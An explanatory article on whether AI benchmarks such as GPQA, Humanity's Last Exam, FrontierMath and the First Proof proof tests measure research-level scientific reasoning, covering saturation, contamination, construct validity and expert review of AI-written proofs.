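# Do AI benchmarks measure research-level scientific reasoning?

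## The claim that benchmarks miss the hardest parts of research

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading rule, which developers and outside evaluators use to score and compare AI systems. Several of the best-known benchmarks take their questions from graduate-level science and mathematics, and by late 2026 the strongest systems answered most of them correctly. The implications of these scores for research are less clear, because much of a researcher's work is nothing like an exam.

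In *Our First Proof submissions* (20 February 2026), OpenAI wrote that benchmarks are useful but "can miss some of the hardest parts of research". It named four: sustaining a long chain of reasoning, choosing the right abstractions (the concepts or frameworks in which to state and attack a problem), handling ambiguity in how a problem is worded, and producing arguments that hold up when experts examine them. OpenAI was presenting an unreleased model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten problems that eleven mathematicians had taken from their own unpublished work. The model attempted all ten, and OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were likely to be correct.

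OpenAI worded the claim cautiously and gave little support for it. It did not define the four abilities, and its only argument was a contrast between First Proof and short-answer or competition mathematics, where a solver need not build a whole proof. OpenAI also stood to benefit if readers came to prefer expert-reviewed proofs, produced under conditions it set itself, to a public scoreboard. It was training a model to reason more rigorously for hours at a time, and it tried successive versions on the problems during training. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts by hand. OpenAI conceded that this fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

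But people without that stake hold much the same view. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), who set the ten problems in *First Proof*, complained that most mathematics benchmarks use contest questions, which they thought poorly reflected researchers' creative work. They took no funding for the project, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company during it. They instead used research-level questions, which arose in a mathematician's own work and whose answers nobody had yet published.

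### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark's questions or tasks are called items. A grader, which may be a person, a few lines of code or another language model, compares the system's response to each item with an answer key. The score is usually the percentage of items that the system gets right. The software around the model under test, called the harness, can split a problem into pieces, call the model many times, run tools for it and check its work.

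FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, shows how these parts work together. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the harness gives the model one problem, lets it run Python code, and cuts it off at a million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). At 660,000 tokens, the model must submit its answer, finished or not. It submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. A correct answer earns 1 point, and anything else earns 0. Under the instructions, the model should also explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

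An invented question, much easier than anything in FrontierMath, illustrates the consequences. *Tiles are sold only in packs of 6, 10 and 15. What is the largest number of tiles that a customer cannot buy exactly?* The answer key contains only the number 29.

A careful solver can prove it. Packs of these sizes make every total from 30 to 35:

- 30 = 15 + 15
- 31 = 6 + 10 + 15
- 32 = 6 + 6 + 10 + 10
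- 33 = 6 + 6 + 6 + 15
- 34 = 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 10
- 35 = 10 + 10 + 15

Adding packs of 6 to those six totals reaches every larger number. The number 29 is odd and smaller than 45, so it would need exactly one pack of 15. That leaves 14 tiles, which no combination of packs of 6 and 10 can make.

Another solver writes a program that tries every total up to 1,000 and prints the largest one that fails, but gives no argument about totals above 1,000. Someone else has seen the puzzle before and remembers the number. All of them submit 29 and get the point.

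The point still means something, since a bad guess would have lost it. But the item requires almost none of what OpenAI listed. The reasoning takes a few lines, and nobody reads the proof. The item supplies the concepts, and the words "unopened" and "exactly" remove the ambiguity. A researcher might have started from a vague question about which orders a warehouse can fill, and would have had to notice that for some pack sizes there is no largest impossible order. With packs of 6 and 10 alone, for example, every odd total is impossible.

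Some of these gaps come from the question and others from the short-answer format. A short-answer question can require very long reasoning, since an expert may need days and a clever change of framework to find a single integer. But the format cannot check the reasoning behind the answer. Accepting only one answer also pushes question writers to resolve every ambiguity in advance.

### Three standard tests and their current scores

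GPQA (2023) has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) reports that specialists score 65–74% in their own subject, while people with doctorates in other subjects score about 34% even with free use of the web. Most evaluators report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset limited to questions that the experts answered correctly and the non-specialists got wrong. Marking is automatic, and in the procedure described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a text-matching pattern extracts the chosen letter from the response. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 94% in June 2026, and Anthropic considers the test saturated, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

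The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in 2025. Its questions are multiple-choice or need a short answer that software can mark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, described an early version with 3,000 questions that was meant to be the final closed-ended academic test of its kind. The later version has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Epoch AI counts nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, who competed for a prize pool of $500,000.

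Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% on this exam without tools and 65.0% with them in September 2026, according to Anthropic. The software company Vellum republished these figures and noted that they did not include a score for Sol, OpenAI's competing model. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models on a composite index, replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of its questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable.

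FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote for the test and, apart from twelve samples, have kept unpublished. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. After finding errors in 42% of the problems, Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026. It has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, the most difficult group. The best result on Tier 4 is now 100%. The tracking site LLM Reference, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, credits it to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, from a run by Epoch AI on the private problems dated 29 September 2026. A week earlier, henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen"), reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before.

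Most older commentary on FrontierMath Tier 4 is out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in the original version, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. By June, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Fable 5 scored well above that, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026).

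### Saturation and contamination

Tier 4 is saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This has happened to other benchmarks too. Humanity's Last Exam was created because models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. GPQA later became saturated too, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index on 4 September 2026.

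In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI attributed the decline of these benchmarks to features they share: the tasks are text only, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts can finish them within hours and still outperform AI. It argued that benchmark makers now have to give up at least one of these features, which will take more time and money. There are certainly harder problems than those in the old tests. In the same month that AI beat Tier 4, Epoch AI published a trial on 68 unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which GPT-6 Astra solved two with a budget of $300 per problem.

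A high score can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data or search results. Abram stresses that an evaluator has to control for both. Choosing questions newer than the training data does not help if the model can look up the answer during the test, and traces of a single paper may be scattered across forum posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), add that contamination comes in degrees, from reproducing a solution the model has already seen to recombining known techniques, as mathematicians do all the time. It can be hard to judge where a given solution falls between these extremes.

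Evaluators have several ways to keep models from looking up answers. According to Scale Labs, the Humanity's Last Exam team used search-equipped models to find and remove questions that a web search could answer, then replaced some of them from a reserve. When Anthropic ran the exam on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it blocked web sources known to discuss the questions. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers and checked the transcripts for signs of copying, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. An online copy of the company's write-up, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives the results as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a difference that depends on the test setup as much as on the model.

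Secrecy is a stronger defence. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private tests or withheld answers. FrontierMath is also private, but OpenAI funded it and has access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4 and their solutions. The one available check is mildly reassuring. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though these numbers are very small.

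### Proofs that a computer can check

Short answers are popular because an expert needs a great deal of time to check a full proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean, a proof-checking program, can mark a complete argument without a human reader because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by formal rules.

Somebody must first translate the problem into Lean correctly, or the software will certify a proof of the wrong statement. The translated proof can also be enormous. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to a geometry problem about unit distances. The proof took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet entered in Lean's library. Lean also certifies only that an argument is valid, and expert readers look for more than validity.

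### Which stage of research the tests reach

Abouzaid and colleagues divide mathematical research into three stages. Researchers create and select questions, develop theories for approaching them, including new definitions and frameworks, and then find and prove the answers. They think most of the important work happens in the first two stages. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, which Grigori Perelman proved only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way of describing how they change.

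All three standard benchmarks test the proving stage, and they require an answer but no proof. First Proof requires a proof, but it states that it covers the same stage and leaves out choosing questions and inventing theories. It included only questions that AI systems could restate correctly from a one-page description.

This makes OpenAI's claim harder to test than it looks. The company presented First Proof as a way to stress-test all four abilities. It clearly involves long reasoning and expert scrutiny. It involves choosing an abstraction only to the extent that a proof needs a new idea within a framework someone else supplied. The selection rule had also removed much of the ambiguity before any model was given the problems.

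### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to sell their models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a comparison that had 15 lines of scores. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counted 13 lines on which one of the two models led. Anthropic had chosen the tests, several lines had no figure for Google's newest model, and on one coding test Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Google's model did. Customers who compare models through an index also rely on some of these choices.

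Whether benchmarks measure research ability matters more when the research is on AI itself, because a system that could do it would speed up the development of its own successors. Developers have to judge whether a system can do this before they release it, and the governments that oversee them need to know too. They could mistake a system that only does well on tests for an automated researcher if they read too much into the scores, or overlook a real one if they dismiss them.

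METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its launch. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The first finding rested mainly on one exercise in training a small language model quickly and on what Anthropic told METR in a questionnaire and a researcher interview.

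## What it takes for a test to measure an ability

The argument behind OpenAI's claim presumably runs like this:

1. Research requires the four abilities.
2. Benchmark items do not require them.
3. A test whose items do not require an ability does not measure it.
4. So benchmarks do not measure the four abilities.

Few people would dispute premise 1. Whether premise 2 is true depends on the benchmark. It is true of the tile puzzle, but FrontierMath's hardest problems surely require a long chain of reasoning.

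Premise 3 is the weakest of the three, though it sounds obviously true. Doctors use cholesterol readings to predict heart attacks, even though a cholesterol reading is nothing like a heart attack. A quiz could likewise help predict which people or systems will do good research, even if answering it is nothing like doing research, as long as those that do well on the quiz also tend to do well at research.

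Someone could save premise 3 by defining "measures" so that a test measures only what its items require. The conclusion then follows, but it is much less interesting. People who read benchmark scores mostly want to know what a system will be able to do, and a test that fails this strict definition might still predict that.

### Coverage and prediction

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test's makers claim to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not observe directly, such as personality. Two of the several kinds of evidence for construct validity bear on OpenAI's claim. Content coverage is whether the test items require the ability. Predictive validity is whether scores predict performance on the real work. Premise 3 treats content coverage as the only kind of evidence.

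In an invented example, an evaluator gives six AI systems a short-answer mathematics quiz, then asks each to prove the same 40 unpublished theorems and has experts judge the proofs. A system's quiz score may not reflect how well it does on the proofs.

| System | Quiz score | Quiz rank | Proofs accepted (of 40) | Proof rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 1 | 22 | 2 |
| B | 85% | 2 | 25 | 1 |
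| C | 78% | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| D | 70% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| E | 61% | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| F | 50% | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, expresses how closely the two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* systems and no ties, and with *d* as the difference between a system's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

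Four of the six systems differ by one place between the two rankings, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. The quiz fails completely on coverage because no item asks for a proof. But the evaluator could still get a good idea from the quiz scores alone of which systems to trust to prove a theorem.

The quiz scores would not show how many theorems to expect a system to prove. System A answers 92% of the quiz questions correctly but proves only 55% of the theorems, and a rank correlation does not measure that difference. To forecast the number of proofs, an evaluator would need past results on both tests to convert one score into the other.

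The quiz can also stop ranking systems in the right order. Suppose a developer trains a seventh system, G, on thousands of quiz-style questions. It scores 95% on the quiz, the best result so far, but experts accept only five of its proofs. Σ*d*² rises to 34, and ρ falls to 1 − 204/336, or about 0.39, although the quiz has not changed. Predictive validity therefore depends on how developers train their systems as well as on the questions, so evaluators have to keep checking it.

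### How often benchmark makers check

Many benchmark makers offer no evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Of the articles, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The standard was fairly low, since it was enough to suggest that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the review's closest item to a check on prediction. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

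Coverage was also often weak, with fewer than 10% of the benchmarks using complete real-world tasks. Most (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matching, which requires the response to be identical to the answer key. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers coded each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It is better evidence about common practice in the field than about any particular test of science or mathematics.

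### The common factor in benchmark scores

The best general evidence against premise 3 is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others with quite different content. Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the rank correlations between them. The median correlation between pairs was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. You could therefore make a decent guess at how a group of models ranked in mathematics just from how they ranked on a coding test.

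Epoch AI warns that some of these correlations are based on as few as five shared models, and that wide gaps between release dates inflate them. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Choosing between two current models is much harder, and the correlation among closely matched models could be much lower.

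The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this common factor. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, so that Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. In its simplest form, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

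A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI notes that on a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tested prediction more directly, by using benchmark-based estimates of models' capability to predict their METR time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. An estimate based on a single benchmark typically accounted for 62% of the variation in time horizons, and the combined estimate did better. Some individual benchmarks beat that figure, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so their advantage was probably noise. These benchmarks did, then, predict performance on longer tasks that they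 do not contain.

Epoch AI also looked for the common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first such sum captures about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight, at 0.30, while FrontierMath Tier 4 has 0.19. Many models lacked scores on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled these in from similar models, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

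A second, much weaker component separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest on this component, which was of borderline statistical significance.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once to satisfy their customers. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but only the deep explanation implies that high scores should carry over to research tasks no developer has targeted. Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

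*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* criticizes the index, comparing it to IQ. Modelling assumptions determine the size of the index's intervals, so a ten-point gain may mean more in one part of the scale than in another. The trait the index estimates is also a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same.

Benchmarks may agree partly because they share a format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They checked for two patterns that psychologists expect from valid tests: tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). The capability benchmarks generally passed the first check but did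 badly on the second. Tests labelled "reasoning" agreed with tests labelled "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with one another.

They then compared how well a shared subject and a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for subject. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model marked the test, a shared subject no longer had any positive effect.

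This weakens the case for extending the common factor to research. Desai and colleagues excluded every benchmark that needed human marking or more than one exchange with the model, and most of the tests in Epoch AI's analysis also use automatic marking. Agreement among such tests is good evidence that a model will do well on another test of this kind, but weaker evidence of how well it will do on a ten-page proof that an expert has to read.

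### Questions taken from research projects

If standard science benchmarks predict research ability, they should at least predict how well models answer questions drawn from real research. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, built a test of such questions, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, whose scores can be compared with those on standard benchmarks. Panels of experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke research projects that interested them into 43 scenarios, such as working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. They then assembled 1,125 questions tied to these scenarios.

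GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond but between 0.60 and 0.75 on the new questions, depending on the field. Its scores varied even more between scenarios. In chemistry, it scored 0.85 on planning how to synthesise a molecule and 0.23 on the NMR task. Song and colleagues concluded that doing well on general science questions does not guarantee that a model is ready for discovery.

The drop alone doesn't establish that. A harder exam lowers everyone's marks, and a test can predict performance well even if scores on the two are far apart, as with system A's 92% and 55%. The more telling comparison is whether models keep the same order. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* gives average scores for eleven models, and at least seven of them also have a value on Epoch AI's index:

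| Model | Scientific Discovery Evaluation | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.658 | 150.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.637 | 147.2 |
| o3 | 0.627 | 147.3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 147.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.610 | 144.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.600 | 142.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.489 | 129.4 |

The rank correlation is about 0.86. The rankings differ only in the order of three models that are almost level on the index. The comparison covers only seven models, the versions and settings may not match exactly, and GPT-4o is so far behind the others that it would probably come last on any test. Claude Sonnet 4, which is not in the table, also scored only 0.447, below the older GPT-4o. Still, general benchmarks seem to have predicted the order of these seven models fairly well.

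The questions are multiple-choice or have short answers that software can mark, and Song and colleagues adapted some of them from existing datasets, including GPQA. Because answering such questions is not research, they added eight projects in which a model proposes a hypothesis, receives the result of a computer simulation or similar check, and tries again.

Question scores only partly predicted how well models did on the projects. Models did poorly on questions about transition metal complexes (compounds built around a metal atom), including questions about their oxidation states. Yet three of them found the complex with the highest polarisability, out of 1.37 million candidates, within 100 suggestions. In synthesis, by contrast, models that answered questions about individual reactions well could not put together valid multi-step routes and did no better than traditional software. GPT-4o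 produced the best routes of any language model tested, ahead of GPT-5. On other projects, such as finding the equations behind a set of data, models with good question scores also got good results.

Because of these exceptions, a general score based on the common factor may identify the better of two models without showing which parts of a project either will get wrong. Song and colleagues tested only eight projects, with a few 2025 models and a single search procedure, so the pattern may have changed. Their absolute scores don't indicate how well the systems of late 2026 would perform.

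### Separating knowledge from reasoning

A model can fail a science question because it doesn't know a fact or because it can't reason from the facts it has. A total score does not distinguish between these two causes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*.

SciReas combines 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks, including GPQA. A subset, SciReas-Pro, is meant to isolate the questions that depend most on reasoning. To select them, two OpenAI models were given the whole suite, each at a low and a high reasoning setting, and the subset kept the 1,260 questions that at least one model got wrong at the low setting and right at the high one. Since the model's stored knowledge was the same both times, the extra reasoning probably made the difference. The gap between GPT-5's scores at the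 high and low settings was 3.0 percentage points on the full suite and 12.2 on SciReas-Pro. By this measure, most questions in ordinary science benchmarks require little extended reasoning.

Their second method, KRUX, supplies the knowledge directly. One model works through a question, and another extracts the individual facts from its reasoning. The researchers then give the question and those facts to the model they want to test. With the facts, ordinary models scored at least 10% higher than versions of themselves that had extra training in reasoning but did not receive the facts. Li and colleagues concluded that recalling the right knowledge is a major bottleneck. The reasoning-trained models also improved when they received the facts, so knowledge was not the only factor.

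KRUX probably overestimates the contribution of knowledge and underestimates that of reasoning. A list of facts taken from a worked solution also shows which facts are relevant, and picking those out is arguably a large part of scientific reasoning. The study's finding that the facts sometimes helped models that already knew them supports this. Another limitation is that the training experiments used fairly old models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

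Even so, the study suggests one way a GPQA score could fail to predict performance. Two systems might get the same score, one mainly through recall and the other mainly through reasoning, and then perform very differently on a problem with no published solution. Li and colleagues also found that benchmarks with free-form or fill-in-the-blank answers did not correlate highly with multiple-choice tests like GPQA, which fits the format effect Desai and colleagues reported.

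### The open-weight test

Epoch AI suggested choosing between the deep and contingent explanations by checking whether an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follows the common factor. The third round of First Proof, in October 2026, came close to such a test. It again required full proofs for ten unpublished problems, and this time it included a system for which general benchmarks supported a fairly specific prediction.

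That system, Humanize, used Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the common factor extends to research mathematics, a leading open-weight model should prove theorems about as well as the best closed models did four months earlier.

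Humanize solved none of the ten problems, and every proof it submitted had major errors. The best closed system solved nine. A four-month lag would have put Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, level with closed models from around that spring, but reviewers found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025. First Proof (2026) concluded that the gap in research mathematics was "substantially wider" than four months.

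On this evidence, the index correctly predicted which type of system would do worse but underestimated the difference by at least a few months. That would favour the contingent explanation. It would also fit the account of system G if open-weight developers train more heavily on benchmark-style questions. But the comparison has several confounds.

The most serious problem is the harness, the software that runs the model. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists a different setup for each of the five systems, and Humanize was the only one with an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems with a single call for each, while MerLean, a harness built on Astra and another OpenAI model, solved four. A harness can evidently make a strong model do worse, so Humanize's score may reflect its harness as well as its model, Kimi K3. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also cautions that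 the systems differed in their models, organisation and tools. Humanize did not lack money, since its run cost about $2,000, compared with $36 for Astra.

The closed systems also varied widely. Siege, which Anthropic built on its closed model Claude Opus 5.5, solved three problems by the count in *From Solvers to Research* and submitted nothing for some of the others. Siege trailed the best closed system by more than Humanize trailed Siege.

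Chance can also strongly affect a score on only ten problems, and a score of zero exaggerates the difference in ability if First Proof is a steep benchmark. Suppose a closed model solves 70% of such problems and an open-weight model is 8 points below it on the index. With a slope of 0.1, Epoch AI's formula gives the weaker model an expected score of 51%, and zero out of ten would be extremely unlikely. With a slope of 0.5, the expected score is 4%, and the model would solve none of the ten about two times in three. Five systems in five different setups are too few to estimate the slope. The 8-point gap is also an average from before either Kimi K3 or Astra was released, and the actual gap in October may have been larger.

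The reviewers' comparison with GPT-5.2 Pro avoids the slope problem because it places Humanize by date instead of by score. It is the better evidence for a wide gap, but it was an overall impression, and GPT-5.2 Pro was not one of the five systems tested.

The lag also exceeds four months in areas other than research proofs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The four-month figure is an average over many benchmarks, so the lag on a specialised test can differ from it even if the test requires nothing unique to research.

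A cleaner experiment would give Kimi K3 and a closed model the same harness, the same tools, and many more problems. First Proof plans to test open-weight and frontier systems separately in January 2027. That should help identify how the open-weight systems fail, though it will make direct comparison harder.

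## Arguments that survive expert review: the First Proof tests

Producing arguments that hold up under expert scrutiny is the ability on OpenAI's list of four that short-answer benchmarks most clearly leave out, because nobody reads the argument. First Proof tests this ability directly. In three rounds during 2026, mathematicians read AI systems' full proofs of unpublished results.

### A right answer, a correct proof and an accepted argument

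The right answer to the tile puzzle is 29, but a solver could give that answer with a wrong proof, such as that nobody can buy exactly 29 tiles because 29 is prime. This reasoning fails because 31 is also prime and 6 + 10 + 15 = 31. The argument about the totals from 30 to 35 is a correct proof. An expert would probably also expect the solver to mention that the puzzle is a case of the Frobenius coin problem and that checking six totals in a row is a standard method. The proof is still valid without this, but in a journal the omission could look like passing off an old idea as new.

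First Proof now gives each solution separate scores for correctness, clarity of exposition, and attribution (whether it credits the existing work it relies on).

Journal referees judge all of this in one reading, and they are not equally good at every part. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) lists five functions of refereeing and argues that correctness, which the public assumes referees check, is the one they can least guarantee for long proofs. A proof checker performs one of the five functions and part of another. In 2026, software certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a complete version that mathematicians could read and follow.

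A referee who is unhappy with a proof has not necessarily found a mistake in it. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes:

- **Confirmed error:** the proof contains a false statement or an invalid step, like the claim about prime numbers.
- **Unresolved gap:** a necessary step lacks enough justification for a reader to verify it. The solver whose program tried every total up to 1,000 left a gap about larger totals.
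- **Expository omission:** the proof skips something that a reader can fill in without changing the claim, such as the six sums from 30 to 35.
- **Incomplete verification:** the reader did not check deeply enough to say either way.

Finding no error in a proof is weaker evidence that it is correct than verifying it. This matters for First Proof because its referees had a couple of days to read the proofs.

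### February 2026: ten lemmas and no official marks

Abouzaid and colleagues took most of their ten questions from lemmas, the intermediate results on which a larger paper depends. They limited the proofs to roughly five pages because of what public AI systems could then handle. They encrypted their own solutions on 5 February and released them on 13 February. In between, anyone could try the questions with any system. Nobody graded the results, and the organisers said that ten questions without a marking scheme were not yet a benchmark.

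The First Proof team also ran a small test of its own on 4 and 5 February, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The models had to answer in a single reply, with no follow-up. One prompt allowed them to search the web and another told them not to, and both asked for the rigour and scholarship of published mathematics. Each question's author then commented on the best attempt. Only the attempts at questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct.

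Some of the failed attempts solved an easier problem. Question 2 required a single function that would work for every member of a family of representations. In some attempts, the model built a different function for each member, which is much easier and already well known. Question 3 required a random process with a certain long-run distribution, and ruled out processes that used the formula for that distribution in their own rules. The best attempt used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general method whose rules use that formula.

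Other attempts contained errors that took expertise to find. For question 8, which involved smoothing a surface made of flat faces, the two best solutions correctly smoothed the surface near each corner and then tried to join the pieces. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the question, knew there had to be a gap because neither solution checked that the pieces were compatible. Finding the gap in one of the solutions took a careful reading. The proof assumed that regions around the edges could be chosen so that they did not overlap the regions around the corners. Both proofs could be repaired, but only with extensive calculation. On question 7, the models relied on a false lemma, and Shmuel Weinberger pointed to an existing construction showing that no proof of that type could work.

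The model's solution to question 10 was better than that of Tamara Kolda, who set the question, because it needed less computation. Kolda later searched for its main idea and found it in an older paper that the model had not cited. She planned to use parts of the model's solution and hoped to credit the ideas better than the model had.

OpenAI shared its ten attempts on 14 February. It initially thought its proofs for problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were likely correct, but withdrew the claim about problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Public models had already solved two of the remaining five in the organisers' test. OpenAI's staff had passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style. They had also asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented on them, so the proofs that survived scrutiny had some help from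 expert feedback.

The totals for this round are unofficial. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. Scientific American reported that the companies' internal efforts did vastly better than their public models, but outsiders could not see how those efforts worked. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much the AI had done alone. For the next round, they decided to run the systems themselves and pay for proper refereeing.

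### June 2026: thirty referees and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes a much more controlled test. The organisers had set up a nonprofit foundation, which accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. The donations helped pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions, including modest research funding for the referees. The editors received none of the money.

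The organisers asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, each contributor wrote a statement on how novel the argument was, how it worked and how hard the problem seemed. An outside expert refereed each human solution, and the authors revised some in response.

The contributors then tried their problems on several public models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They used a service that does not keep queries, so the problems could not leak into later training. The organisers dropped two candidate problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model's search found a paper that nearly settled it. No model solved any of the remaining ten problems.

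This screening lowers scores by leaving out problems that were easy for the models of April 2026, and raises them by leaving out problems with long proofs and problems that the models could not understand. The percentage of problems solved is therefore a poor estimate of the percentage of a mathematician's lemmas that a system could prove. It is more useful for comparing systems on the same ten problems.

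The organisers tested four systems between 28 May and 1 June. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received each problem with a single prompt. The other three were academic harnesses. ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zürich, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had one attempt and up to 24 hours, with no human help. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* ("Results of the toughest test of mathematical ability") (王, 2026) reported that every model had to be available to the public, which ruled out Aletheia, Google's specialised system for mathematics.

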